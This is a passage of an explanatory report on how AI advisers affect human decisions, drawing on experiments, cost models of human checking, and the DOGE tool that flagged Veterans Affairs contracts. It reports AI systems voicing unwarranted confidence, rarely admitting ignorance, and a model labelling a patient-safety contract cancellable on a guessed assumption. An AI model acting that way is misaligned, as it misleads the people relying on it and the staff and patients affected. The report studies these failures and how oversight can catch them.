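Some participants then gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering made sense only if they were more than 50% sure. When the researchers reminded people of the stakes before every question, the share of questions they declined rose from 2% to 8% with the AI system and from 32% to 41% without it. Payment also led people to consult the system less often and answer more accurately, but they were still much less accurate than people without access to it.

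Payment alone therefore helped only a little, which suggests that immediate feedback may have caused much of the effect in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. The comparison is loose, because a person can solve a reasoning puzzle by thinking harder but cannot recover a forgotten or unseen detail of a film that way.

Marcoccia and colleagues designed their questions to defeat one model, and the newer models they checked often answered all but the hardest correctly. The experiments therefore don't estimate how often people go wrong with AI advice in general. But they do show how an adviser that fails to abstain can lead the person it advises to do the same. A board that received only the till data might have said it didn't know enough to choose fifteen shops, but it was much less likely to say so once it had a complete list.

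### Fluent detail raises confidence

People with an AI adviser also feel surer of their answers, whether or not those answers are right. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, average confidence was 65% for people working alone and 77% for people with the chatbot, although half of its answers were wrong. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence in each answer and were about as confident after wrong advice as after right advice. Marcoccia and colleagues found a larger effect. Access to the AI system raised confidence from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

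Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) gives Shaw's explanation. Human experts hesitate, qualify what they say and sometimes admit that they don't know, and these signals prompt listeners to question them. A chatbot gives few such signals and rarely admits that a subject is outside its competence. The explanation is plausible, but the puzzle experiments did not vary how doubtful the chatbot sounded.

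*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes an experiment in which about 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of Nvidia, the AI chip maker, one month ahead. Participants first saw a chart of the recent price and made a private forecast (Çelebi, 2025, *AI made executives worse at stock picking*). The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the share in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to their peers. Everyone then made a second forecast.

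The managers who consulted ChatGPT raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to peers lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT group's revised forecasts proved less accurate than their original ones, and the discussion group's proved more accurate. The ChatGPT group also became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, which the researchers treated as a sign of overconfidence, while the discussion group became less likely to.

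An experiment on one share over one month can show how advice changes forecasts, but not which kind of advice makes people better forecasters. Random assignment determined which of the roughly 300 participants consulted ChatGPT, so the difference between an average rise of $5.11 and an average fall of $2.20 is good evidence that the two kinds of consultation push opinion in different directions. But which group was more accurate depended on Nvidia's final price. Suppose both groups had started with an average forecast of $130. After consultation, the ChatGPT group's average would have been $135.11 and the other group's $127.80, so any final price above about $131.46 would have put the ChatGPT group's average closer to the truth. In a month when the share had soared, the same behaviour could have supported the opposite conclusion.

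One group used ChatGPT and the other talked with colleagues instead, so part of the difference may be due to the sobering effect of that conversation. Decimals are also an imperfect measure of confidence, because a manager who copies a figure from a chatbot copies its decimals. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT's detailed, confident answers impressed the executives, but they did not compare detailed answers with plain ones.

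Other research helps explain why the forecasts rose. The version of ChatGPT in the experiment had no live market data, so it was working from out-of-date inputs, and Nvidia's price had been climbing. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, by Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), found that language models asked to forecast share returns project recent trends too far, are too optimistic on average and give ranges that are too narrow. The managers became more optimistic and apparently more certain, perhaps because they adopted these biases along with the model's advice.

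Asking an adviser to justify its advice may make people more likely to accept it when it is wrong. MIT Sloan describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group (BCG) employees used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts, many of which asked the model to clarify or justify its suggestions. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, the replies appealed to logic, trust and emotion, and sometimes included large amounts of unrequested data and analysis. The logs are good evidence of what such replies contain, but weaker evidence of how many decisions they change. If the retailer's directors had asked the adviser to defend a closure, they would probably have received a longer and more persuasive account of the same till data.

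### A rationale pushes out what only the person knows

The retailer's most important fact was in the head of the manager who ran collections. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, built a similar gap into a hiring task. Their 752 participants played hiring managers and judged applicants on education, experience and personality fit, each rated from 1 to 5. A formula determined who should be hired:

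log-odds of a hire = constant + 1.0 × education + 1.2 × experience + 1.5 × personality fit

Fit had the largest weight. One extra point for fit multiplied the odds of a hire by about 4.5, compared with 3.3 for experience and 2.7 for education.

The AI adviser, Gemini 2.5 Pro, never had access to the fit ratings. Participants didn't see them for the first 20 applicants either, but they did for the next 20, and the researchers told them that the adviser lacked this information. Chen and colleagues had set the weights so that the adviser would be more accurate than the participants in the first half and less accurate in the second. The best policy was to rely on the adviser at first and much more on one's own judgement later.

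Participants first decided on each applicant on their own, then saw the recommendation and decided again, earning 7.5 cents for each correct decision. One group saw only the recommendation. A second also saw one paragraph of reasoning, and a third also saw three paragraphs, each with a separate argument.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the adviser, fit unknown to both | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
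| Agreement with the adviser, fit known to the person | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained once the person knew the fit (percentage points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

In every group, people agreed with the adviser less often and were more accurate once they could see the fit ratings. But those who read the adviser's reasoning deferred to the adviser about four points more often, even though they knew the adviser lacked the most important fact. The length of the reasoning made almost no difference.

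"Crowds out" is a strong description of these results, because participants who saw extensive reasoning still got more than four-fifths of the benefit that the no-reasoning group got from knowing the fit. Crowding out also doesn't explain all of the shortfall. The reasoning made decisions slightly more accurate in the first half, when deferring was wise, and this left less room for improvement in the second. The difference in agreement is easier to interpret. It is modest, but it appeared under conditions that should have made it easy to avoid.

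One of the researchers' published examples shows how a rationale can be persuasive without addressing the point at issue. The applicant had low education and medium experience. The adviser recommended rejection because the company had turned down someone with better education and the same experience. That was a fair reading of the record, but irrelevant if the two applicants differed in personality. In the same record, two earlier applicants had identical scores for education and experience, yet the company had hired one and rejected the other. Either chance or a missing factor explained the different outcomes, but the reasoning shown to participants mentioned neither.

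This is the closest laboratory match to an organisation whose staff know something that nobody told the AI system. The adviser reasoned sensibly from the facts it had, but it lacked a decisive fact that the person making the final choice knew. In the puzzle experiments, by contrast, the person and the chatbot had the same information, and the chatbot's answer was wrong.

The experiment probably understates the problem in real organisations, for at least three reasons. First, the participants knew exactly what the adviser lacked, whereas the retailer's directors did not know that collection orders were missing from the file. Second, the participants saw the fit ratings beside the other two, on the same five-point scale, but a manager's knowledge of customers seldom comes with a score. Third, the participants made the decisions themselves, while the retailer's collections manager, who had the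 relevant knowledge, was not on the board. However, people who have spent years acquiring their knowledge may defend it more firmly than people who received it as a number on a screen.

Other studies support parts of the result. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people overrode wrong advice 43.8% of the time when they saw a plain display of the AI system's evidence, but only 35.4% of the time with a richer display. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, cites research by Balakrishnan and others in which people relied too much on an algorithm when their own information was more valuable, and too little when it was less valuable. Someone who always settles halfway between their own judgement and the adviser's would make both errors. A regional manager with that habit would defer too much on the few shops they know well and too little on the rest.

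### Do accountable professionals behave the same way?

Most of these participants were making decisions that did not matter to them. Shaw and Nave recruited theirs through a university laboratory and Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Chen and colleagues also used Prolific, although 58% to 66% of each group reported some hiring experience. Only the Nvidia experiment specifically tested managers and executives, and it had the weakest measure of accuracy.

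The tasks differ as much as the people. A logic puzzle has one right answer, which a careful person can verify on the spot, whereas nobody could verify the closure list on the day of the board meeting, and even a partial check would have taken a manager's time. That difficulty should make uncritical acceptance more common in organisations. But directors know their business far better than the average person knows logic puzzles, which should have the opposite effect.

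Accountability could make managers either less or more likely to accept wrong advice. *AI shortcuts may weaken managers' judgment, researchers warn* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on a theoretical model from the *Academy of Management Review* in which managers who use AI as a shortcut under time pressure gradually lose judgement, while those who must explain and defend their decisions may gain it. The model has no experimental data behind it. Accountability could equally lead a manager to follow the system, because "the analysis recommended it" will be a good defence if the decision fails.

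Experiments with professionals suggest that expertise gives limited protection against wrong advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared professional tutors with Prolific participants on tutoring decisions. Wrong suggestions misled both groups, but misled the Prolific participants more often overall. When the suggestion came with only written reasoning, the two groups did not differ significantly.

Doctors trained in AI literacy were also vulnerable to wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy diagnosed six fictitious cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Those given suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning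 than those given suggestions without errors.

Consultants showed a similar weakness in an earlier experiment, which the BCG Henderson Institute reported in 2023. Those who used GPT-4 on a business problem beyond its abilities did 23% worse than those who worked without it. Even those who had been warned about wrong answers did not challenge the output. Today's models would probably solve that problem, so the result is weak evidence about current AI systems, but it is still relevant to how skilled people treat a recommendation that looks finished.

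These doctors and consultants worked on fictitious cases and did not have to live with the results. Except for the discussion groups in the Nvidia study, the experiments also tested individuals, whereas a board decides together. One member who knows about collection orders can change a board's decision, but only if they speak up after seeing a persuasive list.

A trial may soon provide better evidence on whether good early advice makes leaders more likely to accept bad advice later. *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment* (Rønning, 2026), which has this as its main question, recruited 102 people with at least a year of formal leadership responsibility, about half the planned number. In the last of three cases, a company has spent $90 million on an AI model and needs another $10 million to launch it, although forecasts suggest that the launch would lose money. Every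 participant makes a first choice and then reads advice to finish the project to protect the money already spent. By then, about half of them have received sound advice on the two earlier cases. The trial had finished collecting data by November 2026, but its results had not been published.

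## Is a fairly good adviser riskier than a poor one?

A fairly good adviser can do more harm than a poor one, but mainly when people overrate it or when its errors harm someone other than the person relying on it. People may check an adviser less as it improves, so more errors could reach the final decision even though the adviser makes fewer. For example, Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* warned that investors who receive AI advice might do less research into alternatives. It is fairly easy to show that people check less, but harder to show that they end up worse off.

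### A worked example

Suppose that a wrong decision costs a company $10,000, and that checking a recommendation costs $600 and catches 60% of errors. If the adviser is wrong with probability e, a check prevents an average loss of 0.6 × e × $10,000. Checking pays only if

0.6 × e × 10,000 > 600, which means e > 10%

A more accurate adviser can lead to more wrong decisions if the decider stops checking its recommendations. For example, when an adviser is wrong 15% of the time, a sensible decider checks every recommendation. The checks catch nine of the fifteen errors in every hundred decisions, so 6% of decisions end up wrong. When an adviser is wrong 8% of the time, checking costs more than it saves, so the decider stops and 8% of decisions end up wrong. But the total cost per decision, including any checks, falls from $1,200 to $800.

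| Adviser's accuracy | What the decider does | Decisions that end wrong | Average cost per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75%, and the decider knows it | Checks | 10% | $1,600 |
| 85%, and the decider knows it | Checks | 6% | $1,200 |
| 92%, and the decider knows it | Does not check | 8% | $800 |
| 97%, and the decider knows it | Does not check | 3% | $300 |
| 75%, but the decider believes 92% | Does not check | 25% | $2,500 |

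The decider with the 92% adviser could have kept checking, at a total cost of $920 per decision, but stopped because stopping was cheaper. Therefore, if deciders know the adviser's accuracy and bear all the costs themselves, a better adviser can increase the number of wrong decisions but not the total cost.

The share of wrong decisions jumps from about 4% to about 10% as the adviser's accuracy passes 90%, because checking is then no longer worthwhile. Small differences between people can have the same effect. If the adviser is wrong 9.7% of the time, checking is not worthwhile for someone who catches 60% of errors, so 9.7% of that person's decisions end up wrong. Someone who catches 64% should check, which reduces the share to 3.5%. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) derives similar jumps from a more general model, in which arbitrarily small differences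 in checking ability lead to sharply different behaviour.

In the last row of the table, bad inputs have reduced the adviser's accuracy to 75%, but the decider still believes it is the usual 92% and does not check. Each decision then costs $2,500 on average, compared with $1,600 with checks. In this example, a decider who wrongly skips the checks loses $60 per decision for every percentage point by which the true error rate exceeds 10%, so the loss is small unless the decider badly misjudges the adviser's accuracy.

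Harm can also arise when the decider judges the adviser correctly but bears only part of the loss from an error. If half of each $10,000 loss falls on another department, checking saves the decider money only when the error rate exceeds 20%. The decider therefore doesn't check an adviser that is right 85% of the time, and this costs the company $1,500 per decision on average, compared with $1,200 with checking. The retailer was exposed to this problem because the loss from its closures appeared in the web division's accounts. A property director whose bonus depended on the shops' profits would have had little reason to pay for a check.

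Comparing total costs also assumes that savings on checks can make up for wrong decisions. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, rejects this assumption for fields such as patent examination and litigation, where errors can cause severe or irreversible harm. Naito argues that what matters in these fields is the absolute number of serious failures, which rises if the volume of work grows faster than the error rate falls. A company that gives its 85% adviser 100 decisions a year ends up with six wrong ones. If it then trusts a 92% adviser with 200 decisions, it ends up with sixteen. However, Naito's argument is theoretical, and a fair comparison would also count the errors that people would have made on the extra hundred decisions.

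### Paying supervisors to stay alert

When a company hires someone to supervise an AI adviser, the supervisor does the checking but the company bears most of the loss from an error. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School analysed what it takes to keep such a supervisor alert, and concluded that the pay needed to secure careful oversight rises sharply as the AI system becomes more reliable. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox (summarised in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*).

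Suppose the company cannot see whether the supervisor really checks, so it pays a bonus for each decision that turns out right. A check takes the supervisor $60 worth of effort and catches 60% of errors. If the adviser is wrong 15% of the time, checking raises the supervisor's chance of a bonus by 9 percentage points, and a bonus of $667 is enough to make the effort worthwhile. If the adviser is wrong only 2% of the time, checking raises the chance by 1.2 points, and the bonus has to be $5,000. The check prevents an average loss of $120, twice the value of the effort, but the company cannot afford to motivate it this way because it would have to pay the $5,000 on almost every decision.

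Yin, Su and Li (2026) generalised the result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct answers, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the adviser's error rate. More elaborate schemes may slow this growth, but no scheme based only on accuracy, including random spot checks and comparisons with other reviewers' answers, can stop the payment from rising without limit as p approaches zero.

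These results assume that pay cannot fall below zero, so the company cannot fine a supervisor $5,000 for each error. They also assume that the supervisor considers only pay and the effort required, whereas real supervisors may take pride in their work or fear a scandal. Knowledge at Wharton maintains that professional norms alone will not keep people attentive when the AI system rarely fails, but the mathematics cannot establish that. Yin and colleagues also found that a company can avoid the paradox by planting known errors among the adviser's answers and rewarding people for catching them.

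Bastani and Cachon expect that, without such a remedy, rational companies will either delay adopting advanced AI, use it without supervision and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The last choice makes sense only if a less reliable adviser leads to better decisions, which one experiment tested directly.

### Recruiters with better and worse algorithms

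Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview based on mathematical ability alone. The applications used data from an OECD survey that had measured people's mathematical skills, so every decision had a right answer. Some recruiters worked alone, and others received recommendations that were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or almost always. The instructions told them how accurate their recommendations were. Recruiters practised on twelve applications with feedback before the 32 that counted. The two imperfect algorithms were pre-chatbot prediction tools that software engineers had built for an experiment published in 2020.

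The table gives estimates adjusted for differences between recruiters.

| | No algorithm | 75% algorithm | 85% algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | Not applicable | 53% | 74% |
| Time per application | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |

Recruiters with the better algorithm followed it more often and spent about eleven seconds less on each application than those with the worse one, which supports the first part of the claim. But recruiters with the better algorithm took about as long as those with no algorithm, so the weaker algorithm seems to have made people work harder, rather than the stronger one leading them to put in less effort.

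The evidence that recruiters with the better algorithm also made worse decisions is much weaker. Dell'Acqua's headline finding is that they were less accurate than recruiters with the worse algorithm, but the gap in the share of correct decisions is one percentage point and could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.5). The gap approaches conventional significance (p between 0.05 and 0.06) only on a ten-point score that also rewards confidence in right answers and penalises confidence in wrong ones.

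In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) criticises the experiment, pointing out that recruiters would have got 85% right if they had always followed the better algorithm. They got 74% because they overrode it too often, and usually wrongly. On this reading, the main problem was under-reliance. Collins also notes that the instructions differed in wording as well as in the accuracy figure. Recruiters were told that one algorithm had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the other had performed "well" and made "some", so it is unclear which difference changed their behaviour. Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the results for time and effort.

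Dell'Acqua's theory helps explain why accuracy barely changed. In his model, a person can either accept the machine's signal or make an effort that always produces the right answer. Accuracy is therefore perfect when the machine is useless, because the person does all the work, and when the machine is perfect. It dips in between because people sometimes trust a machine that is wrong. But the recruiters, working alone, were right less often than either algorithm, so more effort could not help them much. A fairly good adviser is most likely to make decisions worse when the people whose judgement it replaces were better than it is.

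### Consultants who could not see where the adviser was weak

Consultants did 23% worse with GPT-4 on a business problem that made up half of a larger experiment at Boston Consulting Group. Researchers ran the experiment in 2023 with the version of GPT-4 available that April. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, March 2026) reports the full results. The researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

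About half of the consultants worked on an 18-step task to develop and market a new shoe. GPT-4 was good at this kind of work, and those who used it completed 12% more steps, worked about 25% faster and received quality scores about 32% higher. Both the stronger and the weaker half improved, but the weaker half improved more.

The others had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most growth potential. They received a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed what the figures meant. The researchers had tested the case in advance to make sure GPT-4 would get it wrong if someone simply pasted in the material.

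| | Without AI | With GPT-4 | With GPT-4 and introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence and persuasiveness (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Consultants without GPT-4 made the correct recommendation 84.5% of the time, and access to GPT-4 lowered that share by 19 percentage points on average. Of the two GPT-4 groups, the one that had received the introduction did worse, although the difference was only marginally significant. Graders who did not know the right answer found recommendations written with GPT-4 more persuasive than those written without it, and this was also true among the wrong recommendations. A partner who read only the finished recommendation would therefore have had little chance of spotting the problem from the quality of the argument.

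The same model gave excellent advice on the shoe task and poor advice on the brand task, and the consultants had no reliable way of telling the two kinds of task apart. In the terms of the worked example, they skipped worthwhile checks on the brand task because they overestimated the adviser's accuracy. The case also closely resembles that of an adviser that misses a decisive fact, although here the fact was in the file and consultants working alone usually found it.

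Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose the brand case because GPT-4 would fail on it, so the 19-point fall is not an estimate of how often AI advice misleads consultants. The experiment shows that an adviser with uneven abilities can make skilled people worse at a task they could do alone. It did not include a weaker model for comparison, so it cannot show whether one would have done less damage.

### Entrepreneurs who chose different advice

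Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two and used tasks with a known answer. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, instead studied small businesses in Kenya. They recruited 640 entrepreneurs and gave a randomly chosen 322 access to a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp. Between May and November 2023, they surveyed the entrepreneurs about profits and revenue, with four rounds after the assistant became available. The entrepreneurs sought help with problems such as attracting customers, choosing stock and refusing credit to people who did not pay.

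The researchers detected no effect on average, but they also divided the businesses by prior performance. The published paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, estimates that the assistant made weak performers nearly 10% worse off and may have made strong ones more than 15% better off. An earlier working paper by Otis and colleagues put the loss at about 8%. The evidence of harm to weak performers is stronger than the evidence of gains for strong ones. Otis and colleagues report p-values of 0.02 and 0.09, respectively, after correcting for multiple tests.

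Strong and weak performers asked similar questions and received similar advice, so the difference seems to have come from which suggestions they put into practice. Otis and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified set of suggestions in which a generic price cut lowers performance and an addition suited to the business, such as renting out new gaming accessories, raises it. An entrepreneur with good commercial judgement picks out the second kind, but one without it may do better with no advice.

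Among the consultants who designed shoes, the weakest gained most, probably because almost any use of GPT-4 improved the work. In Kenya, by contrast, the advice varied in quality, so its value depended on how well the person could select from it. An organisation therefore cannot infer from one successful pilot that its least experienced managers will benefit most from an adviser. But the Kenyan trial followed the businesses for only about two months after they gained access, and later models may give better-targeted advice.

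### Reviewers who kept checking

The strongest contrary evidence comes from a study of court work. When someone sued for a debt doesn't respond, a US court can grant the creditor a default judgment, but its staff must first check that the creditor's documents meet the legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant for this task with the Superior Court of Los Angeles. It ran on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. For each requirement, it recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and showed the supporting lines in the file.

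In the study, 66 trained law students each reviewed twelve cases, randomly assigned to work with or without the assistant. The assistant was right between 87% and 98% of the time, depending on the requirement, so it was accurate enough that people might stop checking it. Yet students who used it were more accurate than those who worked alone, by 5.3 percentage points on average, and took 26% less time. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes. They accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unassisted students got right, but they gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost from the wrong ones. On six of the seven requirements they also did slightly better than the assistant alone, although these differences were not statistically significant.

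One likely reason is that checking was easy. A student who doubted a date could click on the quotation and read the original page. If a check in the worked example cost $300 instead of $600, checking would save money whenever the error rate exceeded 5%. The decider with the 92% adviser would then keep checking, only 3.2% of decisions would be wrong, and the cost per decision would fall from $800 to $620.

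The study also shows that human review without AI advice can be poor. Los Angeles court attorneys have about four minutes per case. The court had granted all 92 requests for default judgment in a random sample, although Worledge and colleagues found that six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. Comparing an AI adviser with an ideal, attentive human reviewer would not have revealed these errors.

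However, only 11 of the 204 reviews in each group involved a fatal defect, which limits what the study can show about the errors that matter most. Assisted students rejected nine of these cases and unassisted students eight. The students also had ten minutes per case, a checklist and fresh training, and four hours is too short for people to become complacent. The law lists what a file must contain, but no quotation from the retailer's file could have shown its board that the file omitted collection orders.

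### Quiz players who trusted AI too little

In a quiz contest that paired people with AI teammates, experienced players more often erred by rejecting good advice. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 players in 24 matches in *AI, Take the Wheel*. Teams chose their AI teammates from 16 systems built on models such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one part of the game, players agreed on an answer, saw answers and explanations from two AI systems, and then gave a final answer.

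The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly picked AI answer was right 59.4% of the time. The final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 77.6% if a team had always picked the better of its two AI answers. Teams gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI one in 1.7% of the cases where they could have, and failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of their chances to do so. These percentages have different bases, but a rough calculation suggests that teams lost at least twice as many correct answers through under-reliance as through over-reliance.

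Teams were less successful when they had to decide in advance whether to let an AI teammate answer for them. They could mute a teammate that kept making mistakes, but 73% of the time they did so later than was best in hindsight. When both AI systems gave the same wrong answer, the share of correct first answers that teams abandoned rose above 10%. The 36% of business leaders in GWI's research who cross-check one AI tool with another face a similar risk, because two tools that work from the same incomplete file can easily agree on the same mistake.

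The quiz is weaker evidence than the court study about fairly good advisers. The AI systems were right between 30% and 80% of the time, on questions written to expose the weaknesses of both people and AI, so the players had frequent reminders to be sceptical. They also saw their teammates succeed and fail throughout the tournament and became better at choosing between two AI answers that disagreed. A board that decides on closures once every few years gets no comparable practice.

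### When people know how good the adviser is

If overrating an adviser is the problem, telling people its true accuracy should help. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, using transcripts of a 1950s television show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person and two were lying. Participants guessed who was telling the truth, then saw an AI adviser's guess and could switch to it. A random guess would be right a third of the time.

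All the advice came from GPT-4, which was right on 56% of the transcripts. By choosing which transcripts to show, the researchers created advisers that were right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time. Some participants learned their adviser's accuracy and others did not.

The best adviser improved people's results whether or not they knew its accuracy. People who did not know the worst adviser's accuracy did worse with it than they had alone, but disclosure removed the drop. With the middling adviser, people who did not know its accuracy did slightly worse than they had alone, though the difference could have been chance, and those who knew it did no better than with their own guesses. Participants told the researchers that they expected AI to detect lies better than the weaker advisers did, and this expectation led them to rely too much on those advisers. When the adviser was as good as they expected,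 disclosure made no difference.

This is the clearest evidence that misjudging an adviser's accuracy causes the harm, because the advice was the same with and without disclosure. So a poor adviser is safe only if people recognise that it is poor, and one that is worse than chance is easier to ignore than one that is slightly worse than the person using it. Knowing how often an adviser will be wrong because it lacks information is also more useful than knowing what it lacks. In the hiring experiment by Chen, Gao and Liang, participants knew that the adviser lacked a decisive fact, but a written rationale still made them defer to it more.

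### When the claim holds

A fairly good adviser is riskier than a poor one when its accuracy has dropped on the case at hand and nobody has noticed. Suppose bad inputs reduce the accuracy of both advisers in the worked example by 17 percentage points, from 92% to 75% for the better adviser and from 85% to 68% for the worse one. The decider still checks only the worse one. A decision based on a bad file then costs $2,500 on average with the better adviser and $1,880 with the worse one.

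The better adviser may still be the better choice overall, because most files may be good. If a share m of files is bad, the average costs per decision are

better adviser, unchecked: 800 + 1,700 × m

worse adviser, checked: 1,200 + 680 × m

The company does equally well with either adviser when m is about 39%. Below that, it does better with the more accurate adviser, despite the extra damage on bad files. The calculation even favours the worse adviser, since it assumes that a check catches errors from bad inputs as easily as errors of reasoning. A reviewer who only rereads the adviser's argument would catch fewer of the errors from bad inputs.

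On these figures, a company should rarely choose a less accurate adviser to keep its managers alert. It does better to keep the accurate one, find out which files are likely to be bad, and check only those. Similarly, according to Knowledge at Wharton, Bastani and Cachon recommend AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people can focus their checks where it is likely to fail.

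A fairly good adviser is more likely to be riskier than a poor one if errors are very damaging, irreversible or borne by someone other than the decision-maker. The same is true if the people who stop checking were better at the task than the adviser, as the consultants were on the brand case. A fairly good adviser is less likely to be the riskier one if checking takes little effort or people decide poorly without it, as in the Los Angeles court.

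An adviser's past record can hide this problem, because accuracy on good data is weak evidence of accuracy on bad data. The retailer's adviser might have ranked shops correctly for years, when few customers used them to collect online orders. Its record would have looked just as good on the day the board met, even though more customers were collecting orders by then and the sales file no longer reflected how they used the shops.

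## How do bad inputs reach a decision unnoticed?

Bad inputs reach decisions unnoticed mainly because the people and software that handle them check their format rather than their accuracy. The file can open, the script can run and the chart can have a bar for every shop even when the figures are wrong. Information usually goes through five steps between the source record and the recommendation. Someone collects it, someone selects the part the adviser will read, a script recodes it into a usable format, the adviser analyses it, and a summary goes to the people who decide. The table adds four invented faults to the one in the retailer's analysis.

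| Step | Possible fault in the retailer's analysis | Why there is no warning |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The tills do not record online orders that customers collect in a shop | The till totals agree with the bank deposits |
| Selection | An upload limit cuts off the older of the two years of sales | One year of sales is enough to produce a full ranking |
| Recoding | A script turns weeks with no data into weeks with sales of £0 | Zero is a valid sales figure |
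| Analysis | A query groups shops by the office that manages them, not by district | The query runs and the totals add up |
| Summary | An edit attaches a correct figure to the wrong shop | The sentence reads as well as a true one |

Researchers described this pattern before chatbots became common. For a 2021 paper, *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan and colleagues at Google interviewed 53 people who built AI systems in India, Africa and the United States. They coined the term "data cascades" for chains of harm that start with a data problem and grow as the work moves on. Of the interviewees, 92% had experienced at least one. The cascades were hard to see at first and often showed up only once a system was in use.

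Interviews can show that cascades are common, but not how much a particular error changes a result. Later studies measure this by comparing an AI system's output with a correct version. In 2021, people prepared the data and a model learned from it. The later studies reflect that AI systems now clean files and write database queries themselves, so a whole cascade can happen within a single answer.

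### Correct figures about the wrong people

Some facts never reach the adviser, as with the retailer's collection orders. Data collection can also supply accurate facts about the wrong people. An October 2026 opinion piece in Observer imagines a company that launches a product based on a survey of the wrong customers. Every number in the report can be correct, and an AI system will write up a weak survey as fluently as a strong one.

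The piece draws on research by Knit, a research vendor with an interest in stressing this danger, and the failed launch it describes is hypothetical. But the reasoning is sound. A reviewer who compared the report with the survey data would find that they matched. The reviewer would discover the fault only by asking who had answered the survey.

### The Veterans Affairs contract review

One well-documented case of bad selection happened at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a review of all its contracts, about 76,000, within 30 days. On 17 March the software engineer Sahil Lavingia started work there for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that Elon Musk then ran. Lavingia had no experience of health care or government. By the next day he had written a tool, with AI help, to pick out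 contracts the VA could cancel, which he labelled "MUNCHABLE". ProPublica obtained the code and the resulting list, and published its findings that June.

The tool used an older OpenAI model in two passes. The model first read the opening 10,000 characters of a contract, or about 2,500 words, and extracted details such as its total value. It then used the same pages, which usually contain only sparse summary information, to classify the contract as munchable or not. Newer OpenAI models could read more than 50 times as much, but Lavingia told ProPublica that he had to use one the VA had already paid for.

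One contract shows how the cut-off could produce a confident verdict from almost no information. The first pass returned "not found" for every field. The second still labelled the contract munchable, "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services". The contract was actually for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients, and its text described the lifts as critical safety devices. The model had filled a gap with a plausible guess, as the models in the medical scoring test did. The empty fields were a warning, but the tool gave the same one-word verdict that it gave for contracts it had read properly.

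The instructions given to a model are also an input, and Lavingia's were vague. They told the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, but did not define "core medical/benefits", explain which consultants were necessary, or list the contracts that federal law requires. The model flagged internet services for VA offices on the grounds that they were several layers removed from clinical care and staff could probably provide them. It flagged more than 500 contracts because the instructions listed their work as easy to bring in-house, although the VA had a hiring freeze. ProPublica also found that every clarification added in response to past errors dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag. No one had made a similar effort to stop it from flagging contracts that the VA needed.

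The tool valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Valuation errors arose when the model read an outdated version of a contract or picked an irrelevant number from the page. The correct values were available in a public database. A reviewer who opened one of these records would have had little reason to doubt it, because a $34 million contract is not unusual for such a large department. But anyone who sorted the list by value would have seen the same figure repeated, adding up to more than $37 billion.

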